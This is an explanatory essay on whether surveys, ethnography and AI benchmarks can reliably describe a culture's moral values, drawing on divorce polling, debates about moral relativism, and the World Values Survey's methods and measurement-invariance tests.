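# Can surveys, ethnography and benchmarks reliably describe a culture's moral values?

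## What it means to say that a culture holds a moral value

"People in Kenya disapprove of divorce" is a statement about a culture's moral values. Journalists, anthropologists, pollsters and lately the builders of AI tests all make statements of this form. Each attributes a value to a group as a whole, a *cultural value*, on the strength of evidence about individuals: what some Kenyans answered, said or did. In 2013, 59% of Kenyan adults told the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that divorce was morally wrong. By 2025 the share had fallen to 30%, as Evans, Lesage and colleagues reported in *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026). Whether the statement was true then and is false now depends on what it means, and it can mean at least four things:

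- Most Kenyans disapprove of divorce. This is a claim about *personal values*, what each individual holds to be right or important.
- Most Kenyans believe that other Kenyans disapprove. This is a claim about a *perceived norm*, what an individual believes most others in the group approve of or expect.
- Kenyan institutions penalise divorce. Courts refuse it or make it expensive, for instance, or a divorced woman loses her claim to land.
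- The people or bodies whom Kenyans recognise as moral authorities, such as churches or elders, condemn it.

The word "morality" makes this confusion easy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, the word can be used descriptively to refer either to a code that a society or group puts forward or to one that an individual accepts.

On an imaginary island of a hundred adults, thirty privately think divorce is wrong. Hardly anyone defends divorce aloud, so eighty believe that most of their neighbours condemn it. The island's court grants a divorce to anyone who files a form, and divorced people keep their land, their jobs and their places in the choir. The council of priests, which nearly everyone accepts as speaking for the island on morals, preaches against divorce every spring. "The islanders disapprove of divorce" is false as a description of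 their personal values or their institutions, but true as a description of the norm they perceive or of what their priests teach. Questioning more islanders would not settle which of these the sentence means, so a writer who uses it has to specify.

Psychologists have found the first of these gaps, between what people value and what they think others value, in real populations. *Intersubjective Culture* (Chiu, Gelfand and colleagues, 2010) reviewed studies that compared the two. In one survey, most Japanese respondents expected other Japanese to prize interdependence over independence, but most leaned towards independence when asked what kind of person they would ideally be. Poles and Americans endorsed individualist and collectivist values to the same extent, but Poles expected other Poles to be the more collectivist, and Americans expected other Americans to be the more individualist. Perceived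 norms, but not personal collectivism, accounted for differences between cultures in how people assigned blame. Chiu and colleagues suggest that such norms can last without much private support because people comply to avoid the consequences of departing from what others seem to expect, and their compliance sustains the expectation. Individualism is a broad orientation and divorce is a particular act, so we can't tell from these studies how wide the gap is for divorce. They do show that a measure of what people value is not also a measure of what they think others value.

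In the Philippines, public opinion on divorce differs from the law and the Church's position. *The Long Fight to Legalize Divorce In the Philippines* (De Guzman, 2026) notes that the Philippines and the Vatican are the only two countries that outlaw divorce. The Catholic Church fought the divorce bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2024, and a House working group was still reviewing a new version on 30 June 2026, according to the UP College of Law. Yet in a March 2024 poll of 1,500 adults, Catholics who favoured letting irreconcilably separated couples divorce outnumbered Catholics who did not by 20 percentage points, Rappler reported. The statement "Filipinos reject divorce" was therefore a fair description of the law and the bishops' position, but at best a doubtful one of Filipino Catholics' views.

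### Three methods and two standards

In a survey, interviewers ask a sample of people the same question and report the share who give each answer. Pew's interviewers, working by telephone in some countries and face to face in others, asked whether each of nine behaviours was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The results most directly measure personal values, though interviewers can also ask what respondents think their neighbours believe. Researchers must make further choices to turn the answers into a score for a country.

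An ethnographer lives in a community, often for a year or longer, learns its language and watches, for example, who keeps the children, who stops visiting and what the elders decide when a marriage fails. The ethnographer also questions *informants*, members of the society who explain its ways to an outsider. The philosophers Richard Brandt and John Ladd tried this in the 1950s, Brandt among the Hopi and Ladd among the Navajo. Fieldwork can reveal penalties and authorities that a questionnaire misses. But the resulting account is usually written by one person, and readers cannot easily tell how many members of the society would agree with it.

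A benchmark, in this context a set of moral questions for an AI model, starts with a description of a culture's values and tests the model against it. Its builders write questions such as "May a Kenyan wife leave an unfaithful husband?" and attach to each a *reference answer*, the answer they attribute to the culture. Then they count how often the model's replies match. The builders base the reference answers on a survey, an ethnography, the responses of people they hire, or their own judgement.

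Two standards apply to all of this work. *Reliability* is how far repeated measurement gives the same result. *Validity* is how far a measure captures what its users say it captures. Suppose an interviewer asks a woman whether divorce is wrong while her mother-in-law sits beside her, and she says yes. A month later, with the mother-in-law there again, she gives the same answer. The question is reliable, but it may be worthless as a measure of the woman's personal values, because she answers according to what she thinks her mother-in-law will tolerate. It might work quite well as a measure of the perceived norm in that household, so nobody can judge its validity without knowing which claim it is supposed to support.

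Philippine polling on divorce shows how easily people can confuse unreliability with invalidity. In March 2024 the polling institute Social Weather Stations found 50% of adults in favour and 31% against. At the end of June another firm, OCTA Research, found 57% against and 39% in favour, as Cervantes reported in *OCTA* (2024). The two polls covered different questions, so the gap between them is not evidence that either is unreliable. The March statement concerned couples "who have already separated and cannot reconcile anymore", according to Campued, in *Filipinos divided over legalizing divorce*, while OCTA reported opinion on a law to legalise divorce in general. A person can consistently accept one and reject the other. Support also varies with the grounds for divorce. DW described a further survey, run with church-based media, in which 34% supported divorce for "irreconcilable differences"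 and more than half approved of it in cases of domestic abuse. OCTA's own series is a better guide to reliability. Opposition rose from 51% in the third quarter of 2023 to 57% in mid-2024, and some of that may be real change during a heated public debate. All of these polls concern what the law should allow. Someone may think divorce sinful and still want it legal, so repeating the polls would not fix their problem of validity as measures of moral disapproval.

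### Descriptive moral relativism

Philosophers have relied on descriptions of this kind for over a century, chiefly in arguments about moral relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes two theses. *Descriptive moral relativism* is the empirical thesis that moral disagreements across societies are deep, widespread and much more significant than any agreements. *Metaethical moral relativism* is the philosophical thesis that a moral judgement is true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group, so that "polygamy is wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. The descriptive thesis does not entail the metaethical one, since people might disagree deeply about something that evidence and argument could settle. But most arguments for the metaethical thesis start from the descriptive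 one and add that reason cannot resolve the deepest disagreements, so they depend on trustworthy descriptions of cultures.

Anthropologists supplied most of the evidence for the descriptive thesis. Franz Boas and his students, including Ruth Benedict, Melville Herskovits and Margaret Mead, developed influential forms of relativism in the first half of the twentieth century. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures. Defenders of the thesis point to polygamy, arranged marriage, severe punishment for blasphemy, and suicide as a duty of honour or widowhood. The philosopher David Wong draws a more general contrast between moralities centred on family and community and those centred on individual rights.

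Each of these examples is ambiguous in the same way as the sentence about Kenya. Where custom required a widow to die, most widows may have thought it right, they may have believed their neighbours expected it, or priests and in-laws may have enforced it on women who thought otherwise. The custom would be evidence of something different in each case. Similarly, Poles and Americans hardly differ in the values they endorse but differ clearly in the values they ascribe to their compatriots, so whether the two societies disagree about individualism depends on which of these a researcher compares.

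### Can disagreement go all the way down?

Some philosophers have argued that moral disagreement on the scale the thesis describes is impossible, whatever fieldworkers report. Donald Davidson, in *Expressing Evaluations* (1984), imagines an interpreter facing a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter does not know what the speaker means, believes or wants, and can use evidence about any one of these only by assuming something about the others. The interpreter starts by assuming that the same objects, in their shared surroundings, cause broadly similar beliefs and desires in both people. The interpreter must therefore match the speaker's values to his or her own in enough cases to make sense of the remaining differences. Common ground, in Davidson's words, is "not subsequent to understanding, but a condition of it". If a fieldworker reports that a people praise cruelty, cowardice,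 letting children starve and many similar things, it is more likely that the fieldworker has mistranslated the word for "praise".

One reply is that moral words may differ from the words for which this argument works best. A translator who repeatedly finds foreigners wrong about trees should suspect the dictionary, but there is no reason to suspect it when they laugh at different jokes, because people's sense of what is funny really does vary. Davidson thought the argument covered evaluations too. Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, accepts his account of interpretation and asks how much agreement follows from it. The firmest agreement is on rather formal values, such as consistency and acting on one's own best judgement. Davidson himself placed fairness, justice and social welfare far from that core. As Lillehammer observes, communists, libertarians and the Taliban can all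 believe in justice, but this shared belief does not resolve the conflicts between their versions of it.

Philippa Foot argued that the meanings of moral words limit how far people can differ about morality. Just as only some things can count as rude, only some can count as courage or as an obligation. Defenders of the descriptive thesis answer with a dilemma. If courage means facing difficulty for the sake of some perceived good, nearly everyone values it, but a warrior and a pacifist will apply the word to very different acts. If it means facing death in battle, the two agree about which acts are courageous but disagree about whether to admire them. Foot later accepted part of this reply.

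Neither argument undermines the finding that 65% of Indians and 4% of Swedes call divorce morally unacceptable. Indians and Swedes may share most of their values and still disagree about divorce. The arguments are stronger against the last part of the thesis, that the disagreements are much more significant than the agreements, because the definition provides no way to compare their significance.

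### Doubts about the evidence

Other critics allow that deep moral disagreement may exist but question whether anyone has shown that it does. Anthropologists may have arrived with preconceptions, from a school of thought or a political ideology, and seen what they expected. Even an unbiased observer has trouble identifying the values of people who deceive themselves about them, or who sincerely hold a value but fail to act on it. These are serious objections to treating descriptive relativism as an established fact, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they give no particular reason to think it false. Bias can also lead observers who expect people everywhere to be much alike to overlook differences.

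Critics also complain that anthropologists have treated cultures as separate, uniform and unchanging. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* lists neglect of diversity within a culture among the standard objections to relativism. Pew's figures show that values also change. Disapproval of divorce halved in Kenya in twelve years, while in India it rose from 53% to 65%, largely because more women came to disapprove. A 2013 description of attitudes to divorce in either country is now out of date. A defender of relativism can accept all of this. Dissent and change make it harder to know what a culture's values are, but dissenters within a society add to the moral disagreement in the world.

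Another objection is that apparent moral disagreement may be disagreement about something else, which, if correct, would count against the thesis itself. Two societies might both want children to be fed and cared for, and one might condemn divorce only because its courts cannot make an absent father pay. Or one might hold that God joins a married couple and that no court can part them, in which case the disagreement is about theology. Defenders reply that critics must show, case by case, that such an explanation is the best one. For religion, the survey evidence is mixed. Evans and colleagues found that 93% of Muslims in Indonesia considered abortion morally wrong, compared with a third of Muslims in Israel, and that among European Christians the share ranged from 7% in Sweden to 40% in Spain. In Canada, 15% of Catholics and 16% of Protestants called divorce unacceptable, although their churches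 teach different things about it. People who share a religious label evidently do not necessarily share moral judgments. They may differ in belief and devotion, though, so a weaker form of the theological explanation remains possible.

Critics also cite evidence of agreement between cultures. Versions of the Golden Rule appear in the *Analects* of Confucius, Buddhist texts and Western traditions, and many different societies prohibit lying, stealing and killing. Governments across the world have signed human rights declarations. Sissela Bok and Michael Walzer infer a universal minimal morality from this sort of evidence. Their opponents can raise the same questions about it that critics have raised about the anthropologists' evidence. A line in the *Analects* is good evidence of what an authority taught, and a signed declaration is good evidence of what a government was willing to endorse.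 Neither shows how many of the people who revered the book or lived under the government held the same values, and for most of history nobody asked people about their values.

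## How a survey turns answers into a country's values

Researchers began surveying values worldwide in 1981, when the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started the World Values Survey (WVS), which grew out of the European Values Study. National teams have since run the survey in more than 120 societies, in waves about five years apart. In the seventh wave, which began in 2017, respondents rated nineteen actions from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). The actions included fare dodging, abortion, divorce, sex before marriage, terrorism and the death penalty.

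Suppose a woman in Cairo answers 4. Several people make decisions about that 4 before it becomes part of a number for Egypt.

### From one answer to a national average

The woman must first be eligible and then be selected. The WVS covers people aged 18 or over who have lived in a private household in the country for at least six months, whatever their citizenship or language. Teams usually sample in stages, for instance by drawing districts, then households, then one person in each. They aim for an effective sample of 1,200, meaning one as precise as a simple random sample of 1,200 people. The target is 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people and 1,500 in large, diverse ones such as China and Brazil. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so a team that interviews many people in few districts needs more interviews to reach that precision. With a simple random sample of 1,200,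 a percentage near 50 falls within about three points of the true figure 95% of the time.

National teams receive the master questionnaire in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish, and must translate it into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. The survey's secretariat checks the translations before fieldwork starts. Filipinos could answer in seven languages, but Indians only in Hindi and Pakistanis only in Urdu, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social science archive. In India, a language can have a hundred million speakers and still fall below the 15% threshold. The Pakistani team seems to have broken the rule, since far more than 15% of Pakistanis speak Punjabi.

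The World Values Survey questionnaire instructs interviewers to read each question exactly as written and not to clarify it. If the woman in Cairo asks whether the question means divorcing a violent husband or a dull one, the interviewer can't tell her. Her answer may depend on which husband she imagines, as the Philippine polls on grounds for divorce suggest. Interviewers record "don't know" only if she says it unprompted. Most teams in the seventh wave interviewed people face to face, but Australians, Japanese and New Zealanders received the questionnaire by post, and Canadians filled it in online.

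Analysts then weight the answers, because samples rarely match the population. WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey* lists 1,370 women and 928 men in the country's sample for the eighth wave. If half of Indonesian adults are women, an analyst who corrects for sex alone counts each woman as about 0.84 of a person and each man as about 1.24. Weights also undo deliberate imbalances, such as the extra interviews in eastern Germany that a *Codebook* for four Western countries gives as its example. With xᵢ for the answer of person i and wᵢ for that person's weight, the country's average is

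average = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Weighting corrects the proportions of groups the analyst knows about. If the women who agreed to an interview think differently from those who refused, weighting cannot remove the resulting bias.

The International Household Survey Network publishes the raw counts behind such averages in its catalogue, under *World Values Survey* (2023). The network warns that unweighted counts do not describe a population, so the following percentages and means only illustrate the arithmetic. They leave out people who gave no number.

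| Sample | 1 (never) | 2–4 | 5 | 6–9 | 10 (always) | Unweighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 20% | 17% | 19% | 35% | 8% | 4.98 |
| Germany | 6% | 7% | 20% | 27% | 41% | 7.40 |
| Netherlands | 2% | 4% | 10% | 38% | 47% | 8.19 |

Sampling error matters little here. Treated as a simple random sample, the Egyptian data give a mean accurate to within about 0.15, and the gap to Germany is 2.4. The Egyptian mean of 4.98 is harder to interpret. If 5 counts as disapproval, 57% of the Egyptian sample disapprove of divorce, and if it does not, 37% do. Five is slightly below the middle of a scale from 1 to 10, but many people seem to treat it as the midpoint. In the German sample, IHSN counts 298 people who chose 5 and only 60 who chose 6. Averaging also treats every step as equal, so a move from 1 to 2 counts the same as a move from 5 to 6, although only a person who moves from 1 to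 2 gives up an absolute rule.

The average also describes only the people who answered. Nine of the 1,200 Egyptians gave no number, while IHSN lists no number for 226 of the 2,145 cases in the Netherlands.

### The cultural map

The best-known product of the WVS combines several questions. Inglehart and another political scientist, Christian Welzel, plot countries on two axes in what researchers call the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. Its 2023 version covers 111 countries and societies, according to Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New World Values Survey* (2023). The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart’s values* lists the ten ingredients, five for each axis:

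- *Traditional versus secular-rational values* (vertical): how important God is in the respondent's life, whether abortion can be justified, how proud the respondent is of his or her nationality, whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and an index of what children should learn, with obedience and religious faith at one end and independence and determination at the other.
- *Survival versus self-expression values* (horizontal): how happy the respondent is, whether he or she has signed or might sign a petition, whether homosexuality can be justified, whether most people can be trusted, and a "post-materialist" index. For the index, respondents choose the two most important of four national goals. Order and fighting rising prices are the materialist ones, and free speech and more say in government the post-materialist ones.

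The divorce question is not on the list used to place countries on the map, so the woman's answer of 4 has no effect on Egypt's position. Inglehart and Welzel's *Exploring the Unknown* bases its claim that traditional societies reject divorce on a correlation between the divorce question and the axis.

The two axes come from *factor analysis*, a method for summarising many correlated measurements with a few numbers. In countries where people on average give God great importance, they also tend to reject abortion and to take pride in their nationality, so one number can stand in for all three without losing much. International Futures' *World Value Survey Data*, which documents the use of WVS data in a forecasting model, describes an analysis of country-level scores on ten variables. It works roughly as follows. The analyst takes a country's average on each item and converts it to a standard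 score z, the number of standard deviations by which the country lies above or below the average of all countries. For each item j the analyst assumes that

zⱼ = aⱼT + bⱼS + eⱼ

where T and S are the country's unknown positions on two factors, the *loadings* aⱼ and bⱼ show how closely the item goes with each factor, and eⱼ is whatever the factors leave unexplained. A computer finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations among the ten items. The country's score on each factor is then a weighted sum of its ten z-values. Principal components analysis, a close relative, looks directly for the weighted sum that varies most between countries, and then for the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Inglehart and Welzel report that their two dimensions account for more than 70% of the variation between countries in the ten indicators.

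Analysts can rotate any two factors found this way around the centre of the plot without changing how well they fit, so they need a rule for choosing the angle. The rule used here, *varimax*, turns the axes until each item loads heavily on one factor and lightly on the other. This makes the factors easier to name but does not show that two separate forces are at work. Agner Fog compared many studies of this kind in 2020 and found that without rotation the strongest factor runs diagonally across the map, from the traditional and survival corner to the secular and self-expression corner, and looks much like economic development.

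A country's position is relative to the other countries in the analysis. Zero on an axis is their average, not a neutral point between, for example, tradition and secularism, so it moves when the set of countries changes. Countries can also reach the same position through different answers. People in one may be happy, trusting and willing to sign petitions but condemn homosexuality, while people in another may be less happy and more tolerant. A country can even move towards self-expression because its people have become happier, while their moral opinions stay the same.

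The survey's own account of the map is therefore hard to accept in full. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the horizontal axis indicates how free people are from kinship obligations in planning their lives, and humanity is "in the middle of an emancipatory moral progression". None of the five questions on that axis mentions kin, and only the one on homosexuality asks for a moral judgment. The interpretation may still be right if kinship obligations and the five answers are correlated, but it is a theory about the axis, not a summary of what people told interviewers. The Institute for Futures Studies also notes that the published maps are approximate and drawn by hand.

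Countries' positions on the two axes are quite reliable. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, found both large cultural change and lasting differences between traditions in 65 societies. Across 38 countries with repeated surveys about nine years apart, the earlier and later scores correlated at 0.91 on the vertical axis and 0.94 on the horizontal one. Correlations this high show that the countries kept nearly the same order, but they would be just as high if every country had become more secular by the same amount.

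### The index of emancipative values

The woman's answer does count in a newer measure, the index of emancipative values. Welzel developed it from the self-expression axis to assess how far people claim authority over their own lives and grant it to others. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) lists the index's twelve items in four groups.

| Group | Answers that raise the score |
|---|---|
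| Autonomy | Children should learn independence; children should learn imagination; obedience is not among the qualities chosen |
| Choice | Divorce is acceptable; abortion is acceptable; homosexuality is acceptable |
| Equality | Disagreement that education matters more for a boy, that men should have priority when jobs are scarce, and that men make better political leaders |
| Voice | Priority for free speech, for more say in government decisions, and for more say at work and in the community |

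Germany scores 2.4 points higher than Egypt on divorce, where the largest possible gap is 9. If all twelve items count equally and each runs from 0 to 1, that difference changes the overall index by about 0.02. Two countries could therefore differ sharply on divorce and still have almost the same overall score.

In the reply to critics that Sokolov discusses, Welzel and Inglehart argue that the index captures patterns of values that emerge mainly, and sometimes only, at the group level, rather than individual character. On their account, a *cultural value* can be a pattern in national averages even if the same answers are only weakly correlated among individuals. Researchers disagree about whether the questions are comparable enough to support this.

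### Two other designs

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asks about goals instead of acts. In one version, respondents rate how important values such as "respect for tradition" or "wisdom" are to them. In *Causes of Culture*, Schwartz (2009) uses such ratings to measure a country's *embeddedness*, roughly the view that people find meaning through their group and its traditions. A country's score is the average importance of fifteen values, including obedience, honouring parents and elders, forgiving, cleanliness and protecting one's public image. Egypt and Yemen score especially high, and Switzerland and Austria especially low. Embeddedness is also higher in countries where more people oppose divorce, with a correlation above 0.5.

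Schwartz's portrait questionnaire is less abstract. An interviewer describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to have new ideas and be creative, and respondents say how much they are like that person. The WVS has included a ten-item version. People who would struggle to rate "self-direction" can usually say whether they resemble someone. But a woman who says she is not like the creative person may be describing her temperament or circumstances. Her answer doesn't show that she thinks creativity is unimportant, much less that she thinks it is wrong.

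In Schwartz's theory, a society's prominent values express its shared ideals of what is good and desirable, as do its institutions and daily practice. Individual ratings serve as evidence of those ideals, but inferring shared ideals from them is a larger step than averaging them. For example, an average of Poles' personal ratings would miss the collectivism they ascribe to one another.

Around 1970, the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede analysed attitude surveys of IBM employees in dozens of countries. Because they worked for the same firm in similar jobs, he attributed differences between them largely to nationality. He compared countries on four dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. The individualism score comes from the importance employees attached to job features such as time for personal life, which counted towards individualism, and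 training, which counted against it. Power distance combines how often respondents thought employees were afraid to disagree with their managers, the management style they saw, and the style they preferred. Only the last is a preference and the first two describe the workplace, so a country can score high on power distance even if many of its employees would prefer less of it.

Hofstede treated a value as a broad tendency to prefer some states of affairs to others, and his dimensions as properties of countries, not of individuals. The age of his data also matters. Beugelsdijk and Welzel hold that people tend to keep the values they adopt, so values change mostly as one generation replaces another. Since 1970, younger generations have replaced much of the working population that Hofstede described.

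### Which of these questions are about morality?

The nineteen WVS questions about whether acts are justifiable are plainly about morality, though "can be justified" does not mean "is right". Someone can think divorce is regrettable and usually wrong and still answer 5 on the ten-point scale. Only two of the ten items behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, and three of the twelve in the emancipative values index, ask whether an act is justifiable. The index's questions on women's access to education and jobs are about fairness, which most people would call moral, but the statement that men make better political leaders is a claim about ability. Schwartz's list of values includes forgiveness, which is a moral value, but also cleanliness, which need not be. Hofstede's questions are about work, and hardly any ask what is right.

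The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues published in 2011, is entirely about morality. In the first half, respondents rate the relevance of considerations, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, to their judgments of right and wrong. In the second half, they agree or disagree with statements about virtue or particular conduct. Each person gets five scores, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A 2023 revision split fairness into equality and proportionality.

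A purpose-built questionnaire shows which reasons a person recognises as moral, which the divorce question does not. But it does not show what they conclude from those reasons, since two people who care equally about sanctity may disagree about whether divorce offends against it. It also does not settle which values count as moral. Pride in one's country's history counts towards the moral foundation of loyalty, while on the cultural map national pride is a sign of traditional values. Much of the early data also came from volunteers on a research website, who are a poor guide to what a whole country thinks.

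### Who and what is missing

The WVS says it has covered almost 120 societies and nearly 95% of the world's population. These totals include every society surveyed over several decades, and the population figure counts everyone in a surveyed country. The latest completed round pools WVS and European Values Study data for 92 countries and territories, only four of them in sub-Saharan Africa: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Saudi Arabia and North Korea are absent.

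Surveys also miss some people in the countries that take part. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Russia* reports that the Russian sample excluded prisons, military settlements and hospitals. The South Korean team left out Jeju Island, which has under 1% of the population, the Association reports. The New Zealand team drew names from the electoral roll, which the Association describes as covering citizens and permanent residents, so temporary migrants had no chance of selection.

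World Values Survey (WVS) rules require samples to represent at least 95% of a country's people, and teams may leave out small regions for practical reasons. Such small omissions hardly affect a national average, but they can matter a great deal to a claim about moral diversity. The Indonesian sample for the eighth wave, for example, has no respondents from Aceh, which has about 2% of the country's people. Including Aceh would barely change Indonesia's average, but it is the only province that enforces Islamic criminal law, which makes it one of the most informative places to study how far Indonesians differ about morality.

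Some questions are also missing from the data. The pooled dataset has 231 variables, against 613 in the WVS file and 474 in the European one, so researchers can't compare Kenya with Italy on many of the questions Kenyans answered. If a national team drops a sensitive question, such as the one on homosexuality, its country lacks one of the map's ten indicators, and analysts must estimate the answer or omit the country.

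Interviews in the same survey "wave" can also be years apart. Bolivian fieldwork began in January 2017 and Indian fieldwork ended in July 2023. If disapproval of divorce fell as fast as it did in Pew's Kenyan polls, a six-year gap between two countries' interviews could by itself produce a difference of about fourteen percentage points.

The WVS closed its seventh wave in April 2024, when it added India and Uzbekistan, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The eighth had begun that January. The Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* gives its planned dates as 2024 to 2026, but Alexander, in *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, a report on the South African survey, expects completion by the end of 2028. Interviewers in South Africa spoke to 4,000 people in seven languages between October and December 2024. The European Values Study has announced that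 its own new round started in December 2025, with more countries following through 2026. No pooled dataset from the WVS's eighth wave seems to have appeared by December 2026, so the newest WVS figure on American views of divorce dates from April and May 2017.

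## Whether the same question measures the same thing everywhere

The 2.4-point gap between German and Egyptian answers about divorce may mean that Germans are more tolerant of it, but part of the gap could exist because the Arabic wording sounds stricter than the German, or because Egyptians choose lower numbers whatever the question. Anyone who treats the two averages as measures of a value is assuming *measurement invariance*, which means that the questions relate to the underlying value in the same way in every group compared.

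### A model of an answer

Researchers usually test this assumption with a simple model of a person's answer:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error

Researchers want to know the underlying value, such as how permissive a person is about sex and family life, but they cannot observe it directly. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the underlying value rises by one. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose underlying value is zero. The error covers anything else that affects one person's answer on the day, such as a misheard word, and averages out to about zero in a large sample.

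Suppose two countries have the same average underlying value, 2, and the same loading, 1. In the first country the intercept is 3, so the average answer is 3 + 1 × 2 = 5. In the second the intercept is 4, so the average answer is 6. The survey shows a gap of one point even though the average underlying value is the same in both. Interviewing more people would only make the estimate of this misleading gap more precise. Unequal loadings make the gap change with the underlying value. With an intercept of 3 in both countries and loadings of 1 and 2, the average answers are 5 and 7 when the underlying value is 2, but 6 and 9 when it is 3.

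*Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, which introduces the subject to political scientists, describes three levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must match in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions load highly on the value | No numbers yet, but the questions pick out the same concept |
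| Metric | The size of each loading as well | How the value varies with other things, such as age or income |
| Scalar | Each intercept as well | Countries' average values |

Analysts fit the model to all the countries together, force the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal across countries, and check how much worse the model reproduces the answers. Under one popular rule, they reject equal loadings if a fit index, on which 1 is perfect, drops by more than 0.01 and two other indices also worsen. Some methodologists allow a larger drop when there are more than ten countries.

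The test only works if several questions measure the same value. Suppose answers about divorce, abortion and homosexuality all average 5 in one country, but average 6, 5 and 5 in another. If the loadings are equal, a difference in permissiveness would have moved all three averages, so the analyst suspects the intercept of the divorce question. With that question alone, the analyst would have no other answers to compare it with. If the second country's averages were instead 6, 6 and 6, the model would count the whole gap as a difference in values, even if people there merely prefer higher numbers. The test would miss this because it can only detect distortions that affect some questions more than others.

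### Why the same value can produce different answers

Translation is the most obvious reason the same question might measure different things in different places. The nearest word to "justifiable" in another language may suggest "lawful" or "excusable". A respondent who hears "lawful" may judge whether an act is legal instead of whether it is right. The same word appears in all nineteen of the survey's questions about justifiable acts, so a poor translation could shift the answers to every one of them.

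People also have habitual ways of answering questions, which researchers call *response styles*. Sokolov describes an extreme case in which people in two countries are equally favourable to something and rate it from 1 to 4. People in one country choose the end of the scale and average close to 4, while people in the other avoid the ends and average close to 3. Response style alone produces this gap, which is a third of the largest possible. Sokolov adds that, in practice, countries' average response styles often do not differ much.

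Another habit is to agree with nearly everything. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, looked for it in 98 national samples from the European Social Survey, which uses a 21-portrait version of Schwartz's questionnaire. A general tendency to say that all the portraits resemble oneself, or that none do, accounted for 12% of the variation in Belgians' answers in 2006 and 32% in Turks' answers in 2008. Schwartz's theory predicts a contrast between values of growth, such as independent thought, and values of protection, such as security. That contrast accounted for 22% of the variation in Austria in 2002 but 2% in Turkey in 2008. The general tendency was stronger in less developed countries. Some of it may be sincere, since a person can care about both creativity and tradition. The percentages also reflect how much people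 within a country differ in this tendency, so they don't measure how far it raises the country's average.

To correct for this habit, researchers often subtract each person's own average from their answers. Someone who answers 5, 5 and 3 then has the same scores as someone who answers 4, 4 and 2. But if the first person does hold all three values more strongly, the correction erases that difference too.

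*Reference-group effects* arise when people judge themselves against those around them. Two women, one in Cairo and one in Berlin, may both think divorce should be allowed for cruelty or desertion, but the woman in Cairo may choose 7 because she feels liberal beside her relatives, while the woman in Berlin may choose 4 because she feels strict beside her friends. These comparisons can also hide real differences. In research that Chiu and colleagues reviewed, Poles and Americans endorsed collectivism equally, but their personal values might still differ if they judged themselves by their own country's standards.

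*Anchoring vignettes* are one remedy for differences in how people use a scale. The interviewer describes an imaginary person, and respondents rate both that person and themselves on the same scale. For divorce, the interviewer might describe Amal, who accepts it only when a husband is violent, and ask respondents to rate Amal's opinion from 1 to 10. Suppose the woman in Cairo rates Amal 2 and herself 4, while the woman in Berlin rates Amal 5 and herself 4. They give themselves the same rating, but the Egyptian is more permissive than Amal and the German is less permissive. An analyst can therefore record whether each respondent falls below, level with or above Amal, and can add more vignettes to make finer distinctions.

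The political scientist Gary King and colleagues used this method in 2004 to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. Chinese respondents reported having more say, but the order reversed once the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the vignettes. The method assumes that respondents judge Amal and themselves by the same standard, and that everyone understands Amal's opinion the same way. The second is hard to ensure, because people may disagree about what counts as violence. Each vignette also lengthens the interview by a question.

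### Tests of the values indices

Researchers rarely tested the World Values Survey's indices for invariance before the 2010s. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) describes testing the self-expression values index with Hermann Dülmer. The patterns of answers differed so much between countries that the model's estimates did not converge.

José Alemán and Dwayne Woods published a broader test in 2016, using the survey's data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that most of the value orientations it measures were not comparable between countries, except among a few Western post-industrial societies. Their evidence on emancipative values was limited, though. According to Sokolov, their test covered four of the ten cultural zones into which Welzel divides the world, with three of the four represented by one country each, and it left out one of the index's twelve items.

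Sokolov then tested the index in all ten zones, with data from 2010 to 2014. The index failed even configural invariance. In every zone, at least one item loaded negatively or too weakly to be useful. A negative loading means that people who look more emancipative on the other questions tend to look less so on that one. The patterns differed even among the three zones that contain the most developed countries, where Welzel and Inglehart would expect the items to correlate most strongly. On this evidence, the twelve questions do not measure a single value in the same way across the world.

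The three items on divorce, abortion and homosexuality did much better. They had high loadings in every zone, so Sokolov tested them further with a method that allows loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between countries, and they passed across all the countries with usable data. Sokolov suggests that people understand these questions more uniformly because nearly every traditional society has regulated sex and reproduction, whereas political liberty and permissive parenting are more abstract and more Western.

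This result warrants caution. Sokolov followed the guidelines of the method's developers, who thought that comparisons would remain valid with a variance of up to 0.05 in the loadings and intercepts, a typical difference of about 0.22 from the average country. Later simulations, reviewed in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, suggest that researchers may need a limit of 0.005 to 0.01 to rank countries accurately. The result also does not cover Egypt, because the Egyptian questionnaire in that wave omitted at least one of the three items. Most importantly, all three items use the same ten-point scale of justifiability. A national habit of choosing high numbers, or a strict translation of "justifiable", would shift the answers to all three together, and the shift would appear in the test as a difference in values.

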